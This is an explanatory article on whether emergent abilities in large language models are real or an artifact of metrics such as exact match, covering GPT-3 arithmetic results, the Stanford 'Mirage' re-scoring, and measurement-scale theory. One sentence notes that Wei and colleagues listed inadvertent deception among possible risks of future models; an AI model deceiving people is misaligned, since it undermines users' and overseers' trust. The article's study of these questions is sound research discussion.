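# Emergent abilities as an artifact of metric choice, and the dispute over which measure of ability counts

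## Emergent abilities and the claim that they are a measurement artifact

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and whose arrival researchers did not predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. The term came into wide use in 2022, when a group of researchers, most of them at Google, gathered dozens of cases. In tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic and college-level exam questions, smaller models failed, while models past some threshold began to succeed, apparently all at once. In 2023 a group at Stanford University replied that the suddenness was an artifact of how the tasks were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

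The original argument centred on OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which date from 2020 to 2022 and still come up only because both sides built their case on them. Newer models have long superseded them. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for instance, Llama 3 8B, with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, gets every item right on a set of simple additions and subtractions.

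### What a language model predicts, and how researchers score it

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text.

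Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss on a token is about 3 if the model gave it a probability of one in twenty, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and zero if it was certain. Even a very small increase in the probability lowers the loss.

Scale means the size of the training effort, counted in parameters, in tokens of training data or in computation (floating-point operations). For the largest version of GPT-3 the figures are 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and about 3 × 10²³ operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls with each of these quantities along a smooth curve, a power law. Given enough data, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

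$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary of tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The relation held over six orders of magnitude in N, which is remarkable for machine learning, but it remains a fit to data. Slopes differ from one training regime to another, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats such laws as local empirical models and not as theorems.

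People usually care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add, translate or write a working program. Researchers test these abilities with benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" Under the exact match metric, the correct answer, 1053, scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, so 1054 scores the same as a random word. A graded measure either gives 1054 partial credit, because three of its four digits are right, or uses the probability that the model assigned to 1053.

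### The reports of 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first paper to emphasize that a model's loss can improve smoothly while its scores on specific tasks jump. Developers can predict roughly what loss a larger model will reach, which makes the investment less risky, but they can't predict which specific tasks it will be able to perform. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly.

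Their clearest example was the addition of three-digit numbers by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in eight sizes.

| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Three-digit additions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| every version below 6 billion | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, increasing a model's size from 13 to 175 billion parameters should lower its loss by about 18 percent. This is an extrapolation, since they fitted the formula on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The score on three-digit sums rose tenfold over the same increase in size.

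OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steep part of this curve joins two models that differ in size by more than a factor of thirteen. The height of the jump also depends heavily on how many digits the numbers have. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints the largest version's addition scores, which are 100 percent on two-digit numbers, 80.4 percent on three digits, 25.5 percent on four and 9.3 percent on five. A researcher who had tested only five-digit sums would have concluded that the model had barely acquired the ability to add.

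*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", which became the standard definition. The surrounding text adds two conditions, which exclude abilities that improve gradually until they become useful. Performance must stay near random guessing up to a critical scale and then rise well above it, and extrapolating from smaller models must fail to predict the rise. The Stanford critics later named these conditions sharpness and unpredictability, and both terms are still used.

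The paper's examples came from several model families. On an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks contributed by many researchers, GPT-3 rose above near-random accuracy at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. They admitted that "near-random" is a partly subjective standard, and required two of the paper's authors to agree on every task labelled emergent. Both groups include arithmetic tasks, with "modified arithmetic" listed as emergent and "simple arithmetic" as smooth.

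The same looseness affects the GPT-3 curve. The paper lists 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition emerges. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022), a summary for a general audience, describes performance on multi-digit addition as flat and approximately random from 100 million up to 13 billion parameters, where it jumps. Whether 8 percent accuracy belongs to the flat part or to the jump is a matter of judgement, but it is certainly above chance, since a random guess at the sum of two three-digit numbers would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

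Wei and colleagues also did not treat the threshold as a fixed property of an ability. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, and they suggested better training data and design differences as possible reasons. Llama 3 8B's perfect score on simple sums also suggests that the threshold can vary between models.

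They also considered whether the choice of metric produced the jumps. They noted that scoring a long answer by exact match can make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they compared LaMDA's score with its loss on the correct answer. In all six, the loss had been improving at model sizes where the score was still flat, so the smaller models were getting better in a way the score didn't show. But they judged the metric an incomplete explanation. Three tasks that require a written answer still showed a jump under measures that give partial credit. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer in which errors could accumulate. And on the written-answer tasks, the loss curve itself had a bend at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply, which is hard to explain if the jump came only from the scoring.

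### Why the claim mattered, and the reply of 2023

If useful abilities can arrive without warning, dangerous ones might too. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that although their own examples were harmless, larger models may have harmful abilities that smaller models lack, and developers may find these hard to anticipate. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the possible risks of future models. Testing small models before a large training run is cheap, but it makes the large run safer only if the small models' behavior helps developers predict the large model's behavior.

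By the spring of 2023, the idea of emergent abilities had reached public debate. More than 1,000 people from the technology industry signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warning of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford countered that the jumps come mainly from metrics that turn a steady fall in errors per token into a sudden rise in the score. They said a secondary cause was tests with too few items to detect the weak performance of small models. They argued that performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale when the same answers are scored with a graded measure.

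They supported this with a simple mathematical model and with tests on existing models and published results. They wrote that nothing in the paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot display emergent abilities; they were disputing cases that others had already reported. Stanford HAI's own news article, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further. It told readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that if such a thing emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That claim is about foresight, but the paper's evidence concerned the shape of curves that researchers drew after training the models, and a curve can look smooth in hindsight even if no one could have extended it in advance.

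### Three questions inside one word

Much of the confusion comes from using "emergent" for three different things.

1. Suddenness: does a usable ability arrive within a narrow range of scale, so that one model is useless for a task and the next one up is good at it?
2. Forecasting: could someone who had only the smaller models have predicted when the ability would arrive?
3. Mechanism: did something change abruptly inside the model?

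A sudden change need not be a surprise. Water boils suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. An ability can also appear fairly quickly without any abrupt change inside the model. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, the model may keep failing it while slowly improving at each step, and then become able to do it fairly quickly.

Forecasts of what larger models can do have been wrong before. Word in Context is a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at full size, GPT-3 could not beat chance on it when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and proposed a different design. PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, as Wei and colleagues recount. The GPT-3 team's conclusion was reasonable given the flat scores,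 but wrong. A metric that revealed slow progress while the scores stayed flat might have helped, though Wei and colleagues had such a metric for their six tasks and reported that it did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Wei and colleagues raised the question of mechanism by calling the jump in performance a "phase transition", a physics term for changes such as freezing, in which the material itself reorganises. A benchmark curve cannot show that a model has reorganised internally. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes up a stricter standard from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They count an ability as emergent when researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to the model's individual parameters. By this standard, an abrupt curve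 is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and most of the 137 abilities credited to Wei and colleagues remain untested.

Some evidence of abrupt change does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation. However, these statistics include word length and vocabulary, which describe text and are only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs. It regards the question of which changes in behaviour reflect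 a real change of mechanism as still open. Evidence from a single training run, which follows one model over time, does not automatically apply to the claims of 2022, which compared finished models of different sizes.

### The need for a competent measure

Answering any of the three questions requires a way to tell whether a model has an ability, and the two camps disagreed about how to tell. Exact match scores a model that answers 1054 the same as one that cannot add at all, while a graded measure scores it close to a model that can. Psychologists call this issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses the contrast between scaling laws and emergent abilities in those terms. Researchers need a competent measure to find out what a model can do, but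 they seem to need to know what the model can do before they can decide which measure is competent. The sociologist of science Harry Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress.

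## How a steady improvement can be plotted as a jump

The Stanford critics began their argument with a calculation that used no real model. They assumed a loss that falls smoothly with scale, applied an all-or-nothing metric, and got a curve that looks like the published examples of emergence.

### From falling loss to exact match

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* assumes that within one family of models the loss per token falls as a power law in N, the number of parameters:

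$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

The constant c is the size at which the loss equals 1, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. The argument needs only a smooth fall, and the power law serves as an illustration. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, reversing it gives the chance p that the model produces the correct token:

$$p(N) = \exp(-\ell(N))$$

A loss of 0.11, for instance, corresponds to a chance of 0.9.

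Suppose now that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the researcher uses exact match. If every token has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = \exp(-L\,\ell(N))$$

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that one must change, add or remove to turn the model's answer into the right one. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is roughly

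$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

The true figure is slightly higher, because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens. The table gives both scores for answers of 5 and 20 tokens.

| Chance p of a correct token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected errors, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected errors, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
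| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

On a 20-token answer, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes four errors on average, but its exact match score stays below one in a thousand. Raising the accuracy from 0.9 to 0.97 removes only 1.4 errors on average, but the exact match score rises from 12 to 54 percent. The effect is smaller with five tokens, which Niroula, in a personal note on the dispute, illustrates with guessing a five-letter word in the puzzle game Wordle.

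The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the chance of getting each token right from a published score. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 1 percent on three-digit addition. If each answer counts as four tokens, one per digit, the chance per token is the fourth root of the score. That gives 0.32 for this model, 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 8 percent, and 0.95 for the largest, which scored 80 percent. The chance per token rises by about 0.19 per doubling of the parameters over the first interval and 0.11 over the second, so it shows no late surge. Four tokens is a simplification, since some answers have only three digits and one token can hold several digits, but assuming three tokens would give a similar result.

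### What the calculation assumes

The Stanford group concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. They also concede, in an appendix, that a constant chance of error per token is "empirically false", and they keep that assumption because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the scope of their paper.

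The jump depends on how errors are spread across answers. If a model gets each answer either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match rises in step with p, with no late surge. A model with p = 0.7 would then score 70 percent on five-token answers, instead of the 17 percent it would score if its errors were independent.

The value of p also changes when the problems get longer. The largest GPT-3 answered 80.4 percent of three-digit sums correctly. If a four-digit sum only added one more token with the same chance of being right, the model would have answered about 76 percent correctly. It answered 25.5 percent correctly, so each digit of a longer sum must have been harder to get right.

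General scaling laws also give too little support to the assumption that the loss falls smoothly. The Stanford paper cites them as one reason to expect a smooth fall, but they describe an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth average does not guarantee that the loss on answers to sums falls smoothly too. The loss on those answers would also have to fall much faster than the average. In the formula, the negative logarithm of the exact match score equals L times the loss per token, so the published GPT-3 scores imply an exponent of about 0.8 to 0.9 for this loss, whatever the value of L. That is more than ten times the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text. With an exponent of 0.076, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 60 billion times as many parameters.

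### Tests too small to register weak performance

A flat line at zero may only mean that the test is too short. The resolution of a test is the smallest score above zero that it can register, which is 1 percent for a test with 100 questions. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* compares this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. One flip can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, two flips can also give 0.5, and F flips give estimates in steps of 1/F.

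A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about a 90 percent chance (0.999 to the 100th power) of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. On a 1,000-question test, it would still score zero 37 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

This affects all-or-nothing measures most because their scores are so low. In the table above, the models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 would both almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 answers of 20 tokens each. Their average numbers of errors per answer, ten and six, would be easy to tell apart on the same test.

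Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem near the score expected from guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses averages 25 percent, but its score typically lands about four points above or below that. A slightly better model that is right 27 percent of the time could not be distinguished from a guesser. A longer test solves this without changing the metric, and the Stanford group also tried that on GPT-3.

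### Steep curves and discontinuous ones

Exact match scores a single answer as either 0 or 1, but the expected average over many answers is p^L, which is a smooth function of p. It is nearly flat at low values of p and steep at high ones. For a 20-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the expected average, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.98 adds 12 points. Summaries of the argument often confuse the single score with the average and say that exact match produces jumps because it is not smooth. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, explains the sharp jumps under accuracy and exact match by remarking that these metrics "are non-smooth, after all". The Stanford paper calls exact match nonlinear and reserves "discontinuous" for a different metric, the multiple-choice grade.

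Longer answers make the jump sharper if the horizontal axis shows p. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, illustrates this with coins. As each coin's chance of landing heads increases, the chance that all k coins land heads rises later and more sharply when k is larger.

If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of model size and the loss follows a power law, a longer answer moves the whole rise in the exact match score towards larger models without changing its shape. The score passes 10 percent when the number of tokens in the answer times the loss per token equals 2.3, and 90 percent when that product equals 0.105. Between those two points the loss must fall by a factor of 22, whether the answer has 5 tokens or 20. With an exponent of 0.9, that takes about thirty times as many parameters. The shapes can easily look different on a plot, because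 for a short answer the flat part of the curve may lie to the left of the smallest model tested.

In this model, the length of the answer determines where the rise occurs, and how fast the loss falls determines how abrupt it is. A thirtyfold range is wide compared with the twofold to eightfold differences in size that are common between models in some families.

### Yes-or-no scores and the spread of difficulty

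The multiple-choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise, so the grade on a single question is discontinuous. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 still gets 0, but a further increase of 0.02 raises its grade to 1. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, changes gradually. It falls from 0.98 to 0.52 over the first improvement and from 0.52 to 0.48 over the second.

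*Emergent abilities and grokking* compares such thresholds to a hurdle. An athlete's jumping height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period.

A benchmark's average score can rise gradually even if every question flips from 0 to 1 at a particular model size. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with its own threshold size, above which models answer it correctly. A model's score is then the share of questions whose thresholds lie below its size. If the thresholds are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range of sizes, each tenfold increase in size adds about 33 percentage points. If 900 of the thresholds lie within a factor of two, the score rises by 90 points over that doubling.

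A yes-or-no metric therefore cannot make a benchmark score jump unless many questions become solvable at about the same scale. That is plausible for three-digit sums, which are very similar. It is more surprising for an exam such as MMLU, whose many subjects vary in difficulty, so a jump there needs a further explanation, such as a shared difficulty with the multiple-choice format.

In one demonstration, the Stanford group trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The group then counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. The share of reconstructed photographs rose sharply with network size, but only for particular cutoffs. In those cases, the errors for many photographs must have fallen below the cutoff at similar network sizes.

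### The labels on the vertical axis

The critics can point to a smooth quantity behind a sudden rise, but the same kind of rescaling can also make a gradual rise look sudden. Taking the fifth root of the exact match scores in the table for five-token answers turns 0.03, 0.17, 0.59 and 0.86 back into 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97. Raising the latter four numbers to the twentieth power produces a steep curve. Neither operation requires new data. If a score keeps rising with scale, the vertical axis can be rescaled to make the curve straight or as steep as one likes. The shape of a curve alone therefore cannot show whether an ability arrived suddenly or gradually.

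Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Two of his types are relevant here.

- On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. The hardness scale for minerals ranks each mineral above the ones it is harder than, and any other set of numbers in the same order would do as well.
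- On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an example. One may convert it to Fahrenheit with an equation of the form x′ = ax + b, but one may not, for instance, square it.

Stevens also proposed a test for interval scales, which a scale fails if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values. Exact match passes as a count of correct answers, since 80 correct sums are ten times as many as 8. But it has not been shown to be an interval scale of the ability to add, because nothing establishes that going from 8 to 18 percent takes as much additional ability as going from 70 to 80 percent. The same is true of token edit distance. Claims that ability "jumped" or "improved steadily" compare the sizes of differences, so they need an interval scale of ability, which neither side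 of the dispute has.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) attributes to Stevens the rule that, in such cases, researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate choice of numbers. Stevens himself was less strict. He considered it improper to compute averages from ordinal scales, as psychologists regularly did, but he noted that the practice often led to fruitful results and saw no point in outlawing it. By the same reasoning, a straight line through test scores may be useful if it predicts the next model's scores well, but its straightness alone would not make it useful.

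Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed how easily such comparisons go wrong when the score is a probability of answering correctly. In a hypothetical memory experiment, researchers test people after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct answers drops more in one condition than in the other. Whether people forgot faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible relations, all of which had better memories producing more correct answers. Under two of them, people forgot faster in the condition where the score dropped more. Under another, they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and under the last, they forgot more slowly in the condition where the score dropped more.

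The table of exact match scores contains a similar reversal. Suppose one new model raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 and a later one raises it from 0.9 to 0.97. The later improvement is about twice as large when measured by exact match on five tokens, at 27 points against 14, but the earlier one is nearly three times as large when measured by the chance per token.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues revisited Loftus's article more than three decades later and called effects of this kind "removable", because a change of scale can make them disappear. Effects in which two lines cross are not removable. If one condition gives the better score after 5 seconds and the worse score after 20, no change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can undo the crossing. Psychologists still study this problem, and *The monotonic linear model* (2024) is about testing whether an effect is removable.

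### The horizontal axis

The horizontal axis raises the same issue. The 2022 plots show accuracy against the logarithm of scale, measured in training computation or parameters, so each step to the right multiplies the scale by a fixed amount. Critics objected that the curves might look smooth on a linear axis. Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that he had replotted one of the original curves on a linear axis and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. He also argued that a logarithmic axis is natural because developers scale their models by multiples. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times the last.

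That is a good reason to prefer a logarithmic axis for predicting what the next, much larger model will do. But the choice of axis affects how sudden a rise looks. GPT-3's tenfold rise on three-digit sums, between its two largest versions, takes up about a third of a logarithmic axis that starts at 100 million parameters and more than nine tenths of a linear axis that starts at zero, so it looks steep on the first and gradual on the second. Definitions of emergence that mention straight lines also depend on this choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes emergent abilities as those that researchers cannot "linearly" extrapolate from smaller models, but whether an extrapolation is linear depends on the axes.

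Wei also considered logarithmic scales on both axes. Because accuracy is often zero, which has no finite logarithm, he recommended plotting the error rate instead. He reported that the curve kept its shape. However, the error rate shows early progress poorly. If accuracy rises from 0.1 to 1 to 8 percent, the error rate falls from 99.9 to 99 to 92 percent, which looks flat even on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of accuracy would show a steady climb, provided the test had enough questions to keep the lowest scores above zero.

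The Stanford group also lists sparse sampling of large models among the causes of apparent jumps. In Wei's strongest version of this objection, a model with 1,000,000 parameters seems unlikely to be guessing while one with 1,000,001 is right 90 percent of the time, so with enough models of intermediate sizes, any curve should look continuous. Wei accepts this in principle but answers that researchers do not have such finely spaced models. He adds that a denser series would still show scores that stay flat up to some size and then start to rise, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise.

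Wei is right that testing too few models cannot create a flat stretch, but it can make the rise after it look more abrupt, as with GPT-3, where no model was tested between the two largest versions. A flat stretch alone proves little, because every task is beyond a model with one or two parameters. Wei mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that the definition of emergence should therefore specify a minimum model size.

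### What relabelling preserves, and what re-scoring adds

Any relabelling of the score axis that keeps higher scores above lower ones also keeps the models in the same order. If a larger model does worse than a smaller one, it will do worse on every such version of the axis. Wei points to tasks on which performance fell over several sizes before rising sharply, and no such relabelling can turn that into a steady rise. Flat stretches also stay flat, because models with equal scores will still have equal scores. If researchers test many closely spaced sizes and find a group of low scores, a group of high scores and none in between, relabelling can narrow the gap on the plot but cannot put a model inside it.

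These features are more informative than steepness, but they belong to the scores and not necessarily to the models. A flat stretch at zero may hide real differences that the metric doesn't capture or that the test was too short to detect. To check for such differences, researchers have to rescore the models' answers with a different metric.

Re-scoring differs from relabelling because it can use information that the original score does not contain. A model that always misses by one digit and a model that writes nonsense both score zero on exact match, so any relabelling of that score gives them the same number. Token edit distance gives them different scores.

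Scoring the same answers with a different metric can even reverse the ranking of two models. One model might get every token right in half of its five-token answers and every token wrong in the other half, while another gets exactly one token wrong in every answer. The first scores 50 percent on exact match and averages 2.5 errors per answer, while the second scores zero and averages 1 error.

The Stanford formula rules out such cases because it assumes that a single value, p, determines both scores. Within the formula, edit distance gives the same information as exact match on a different scale, so the calculation can show only that a steady improvement could lie behind a jump. Showing that one does requires real models' answers or the probabilities they assigned.

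A graded measure does not guarantee a smooth curve. *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes networks learning parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their loss, a graded measure, dropped abruptly during training. Gradual progress showed up only in the weights the networks gave to the relevant bits, and a researcher would have needed to know which bits those were to look for it.

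Every re-scoring rule depends on a decision about which mistakes are small. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the model has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 would be far better by numerical distance, because it is off by only 25, but worse by edit distance, because three of its four digits are wrong.

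## Re-scoring the answers of existing models

When researchers re-score existing models' answers under another metric, the answers stay the same, so any difference between the two curves comes from the metric. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* centers on tests of this kind and won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The creators of BIG-bench had the idea slightly earlier.

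### Smooth log-probabilities behind jumps in accuracy

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled the 204 tasks of BIG-bench. In 2022 they reported that performance on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, while on others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which they called "breakthrough" behaviour. They also looked at the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, or its log-probability. Wei recounts that this improved smoothly across model sizes, even where accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues followed the same procedure when they compared loss and accuracy on six tasks, and their results confirmed the finding.

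The log-probability a model gives the right answer can rise without the model getting better at the task. Suppose a model cannot add but has learned that the answer to a certain kind of sum is a three-digit number, and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 of those numbers. It gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 900, which may be thousands of times higher than the probability a smaller model gave it.

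Wei and colleagues found a related problem in three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options both rose. The researchers attribute this to larger models giving fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, a small model that puts 0.99 on one of two options at random gives the correct option an average log-probability of about −2.3. A model that puts 0.5 on each gives it a much higher −0.69, though both models are right half the time. In all three tasks, the averages for correct and wrong options diverged only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially.

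*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar pattern in six BIG-bench tasks with breakthroughs. It tracked the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of the correct and incorrect options. Accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once a model's perplexity on general text fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. This gap is a graded quantity and is closer to the ability being tested than the log-probability of the correct option alone, since choosing an answer means telling the options apart.

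### Partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic

The Stanford group began with GPT-3 because outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The group asked them to multiply two 2-digit numbers and to add two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. It then scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance.

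Performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size when scored by exact match. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports a smooth and predictable improvement when the same answers are scored by token edit distance. Koyejo described the idea to Quanta Magazine as asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. As the Stanford group had predicted from its formula, exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length.

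The prediction would have failed if the smaller models had been writing random digits. They would have got more than three digits in every four wrong, regardless of size, and their edit distance would have stayed flat. The improvement suggests that their answers depended on the question, though not necessarily that they were adding. A rough estimate often gives the first digit of a sum, and the last digits of the two numbers determine its last digit. A model that used both shortcuts would earn half the credit on a four-digit answer without carrying.

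Four models are also very few for a claim about the shape of a curve. The two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, about twice the gap in the GPT-3 curve from 2022, and it is unclear from these answers whether edit distance fell steadily or dropped suddenly between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in several of the edit distance curves that the paper calls smooth. They also object that the paper claims a "qualitative" match between the curves and its mathematical model without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

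### Longer tests and the meaning of "above chance"

If the formula is right, small models should score slightly above zero even on exact match, and a test with enough problems should show this. The group therefore generated more problems for both tasks. All four models now scored above chance, and the scores rose with size roughly as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence against the claim that the ability was absent from the smaller models, but a model can beat chance here with very low accuracy. Someone who always guessed the most common sum of two 4-digit numbers would be right once in 9,000 tries. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right does nine times better than that, but it is still useless as a calculator.

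The plot of these results uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent looks as large as one from 10 to 100 percent. Berti and colleagues argue that this hides the jump. By their reading of the plot, accuracy on answers of three to five digits rises from below 10 percent in the smaller models to nearly 100 percent in the largest, and they see no "evaporation" of emergence in this rise. The logarithmic axis is needed to show that the small models score above zero, but for someone who needs a model that can add, three sizes still fail and the fourth succeeds.

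### Counting the metrics in BIG-bench

PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relied on published results for these model families. The paper argues that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable metric, while an artifact should appear mainly under all-or-nothing metrics. Wei rejects the claim that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable metric, because for many tasks people want the exact answer.

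To find possible jumps, they used an emergence score that the creators of BIG-bench had devised. It takes the scores y₁, y₂ and so on of the models in one family on one task, from smallest to largest:

$$\text{emergence score} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\operatorname{argmax}_i y_i - \operatorname{argmin}_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the worst score belongs to a larger model than the best one. The bottom is the size of a typical step in score from one model to the next, based on the median so that a single huge step hardly affects it. The result is high when most steps are tiny and the total rise is large.

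*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports that at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench showed possible emergence by this score. Its text states no cutoff. Berti and colleagues give the cutoff as 100 and consider it too strict. Their example is four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10. Dividing the total rise of 85 points by the median step gives an emergence score of 8.5. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but their example scores below 20 as well.

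The table compares their example with some invented ones.

| Scores in percent, smallest model first | Total rise | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1, 1.1, 1, 1.1, 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 90 | 89 | 1 | 89 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 90 | 90 | 0 | undefined |

A model family whose best model gets 5 percent right can score far higher than one that jumps from 20 to 90 percent, because its smaller models' accuracies are closer together. The last row fits the definition of emergence best, but there the formula divides by zero. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, the best-known example of emergence, rises by 79 to 80 points in total, so it would pass a cutoff of 100 only if the typical step between neighbouring model sizes were below about 0.8 points.

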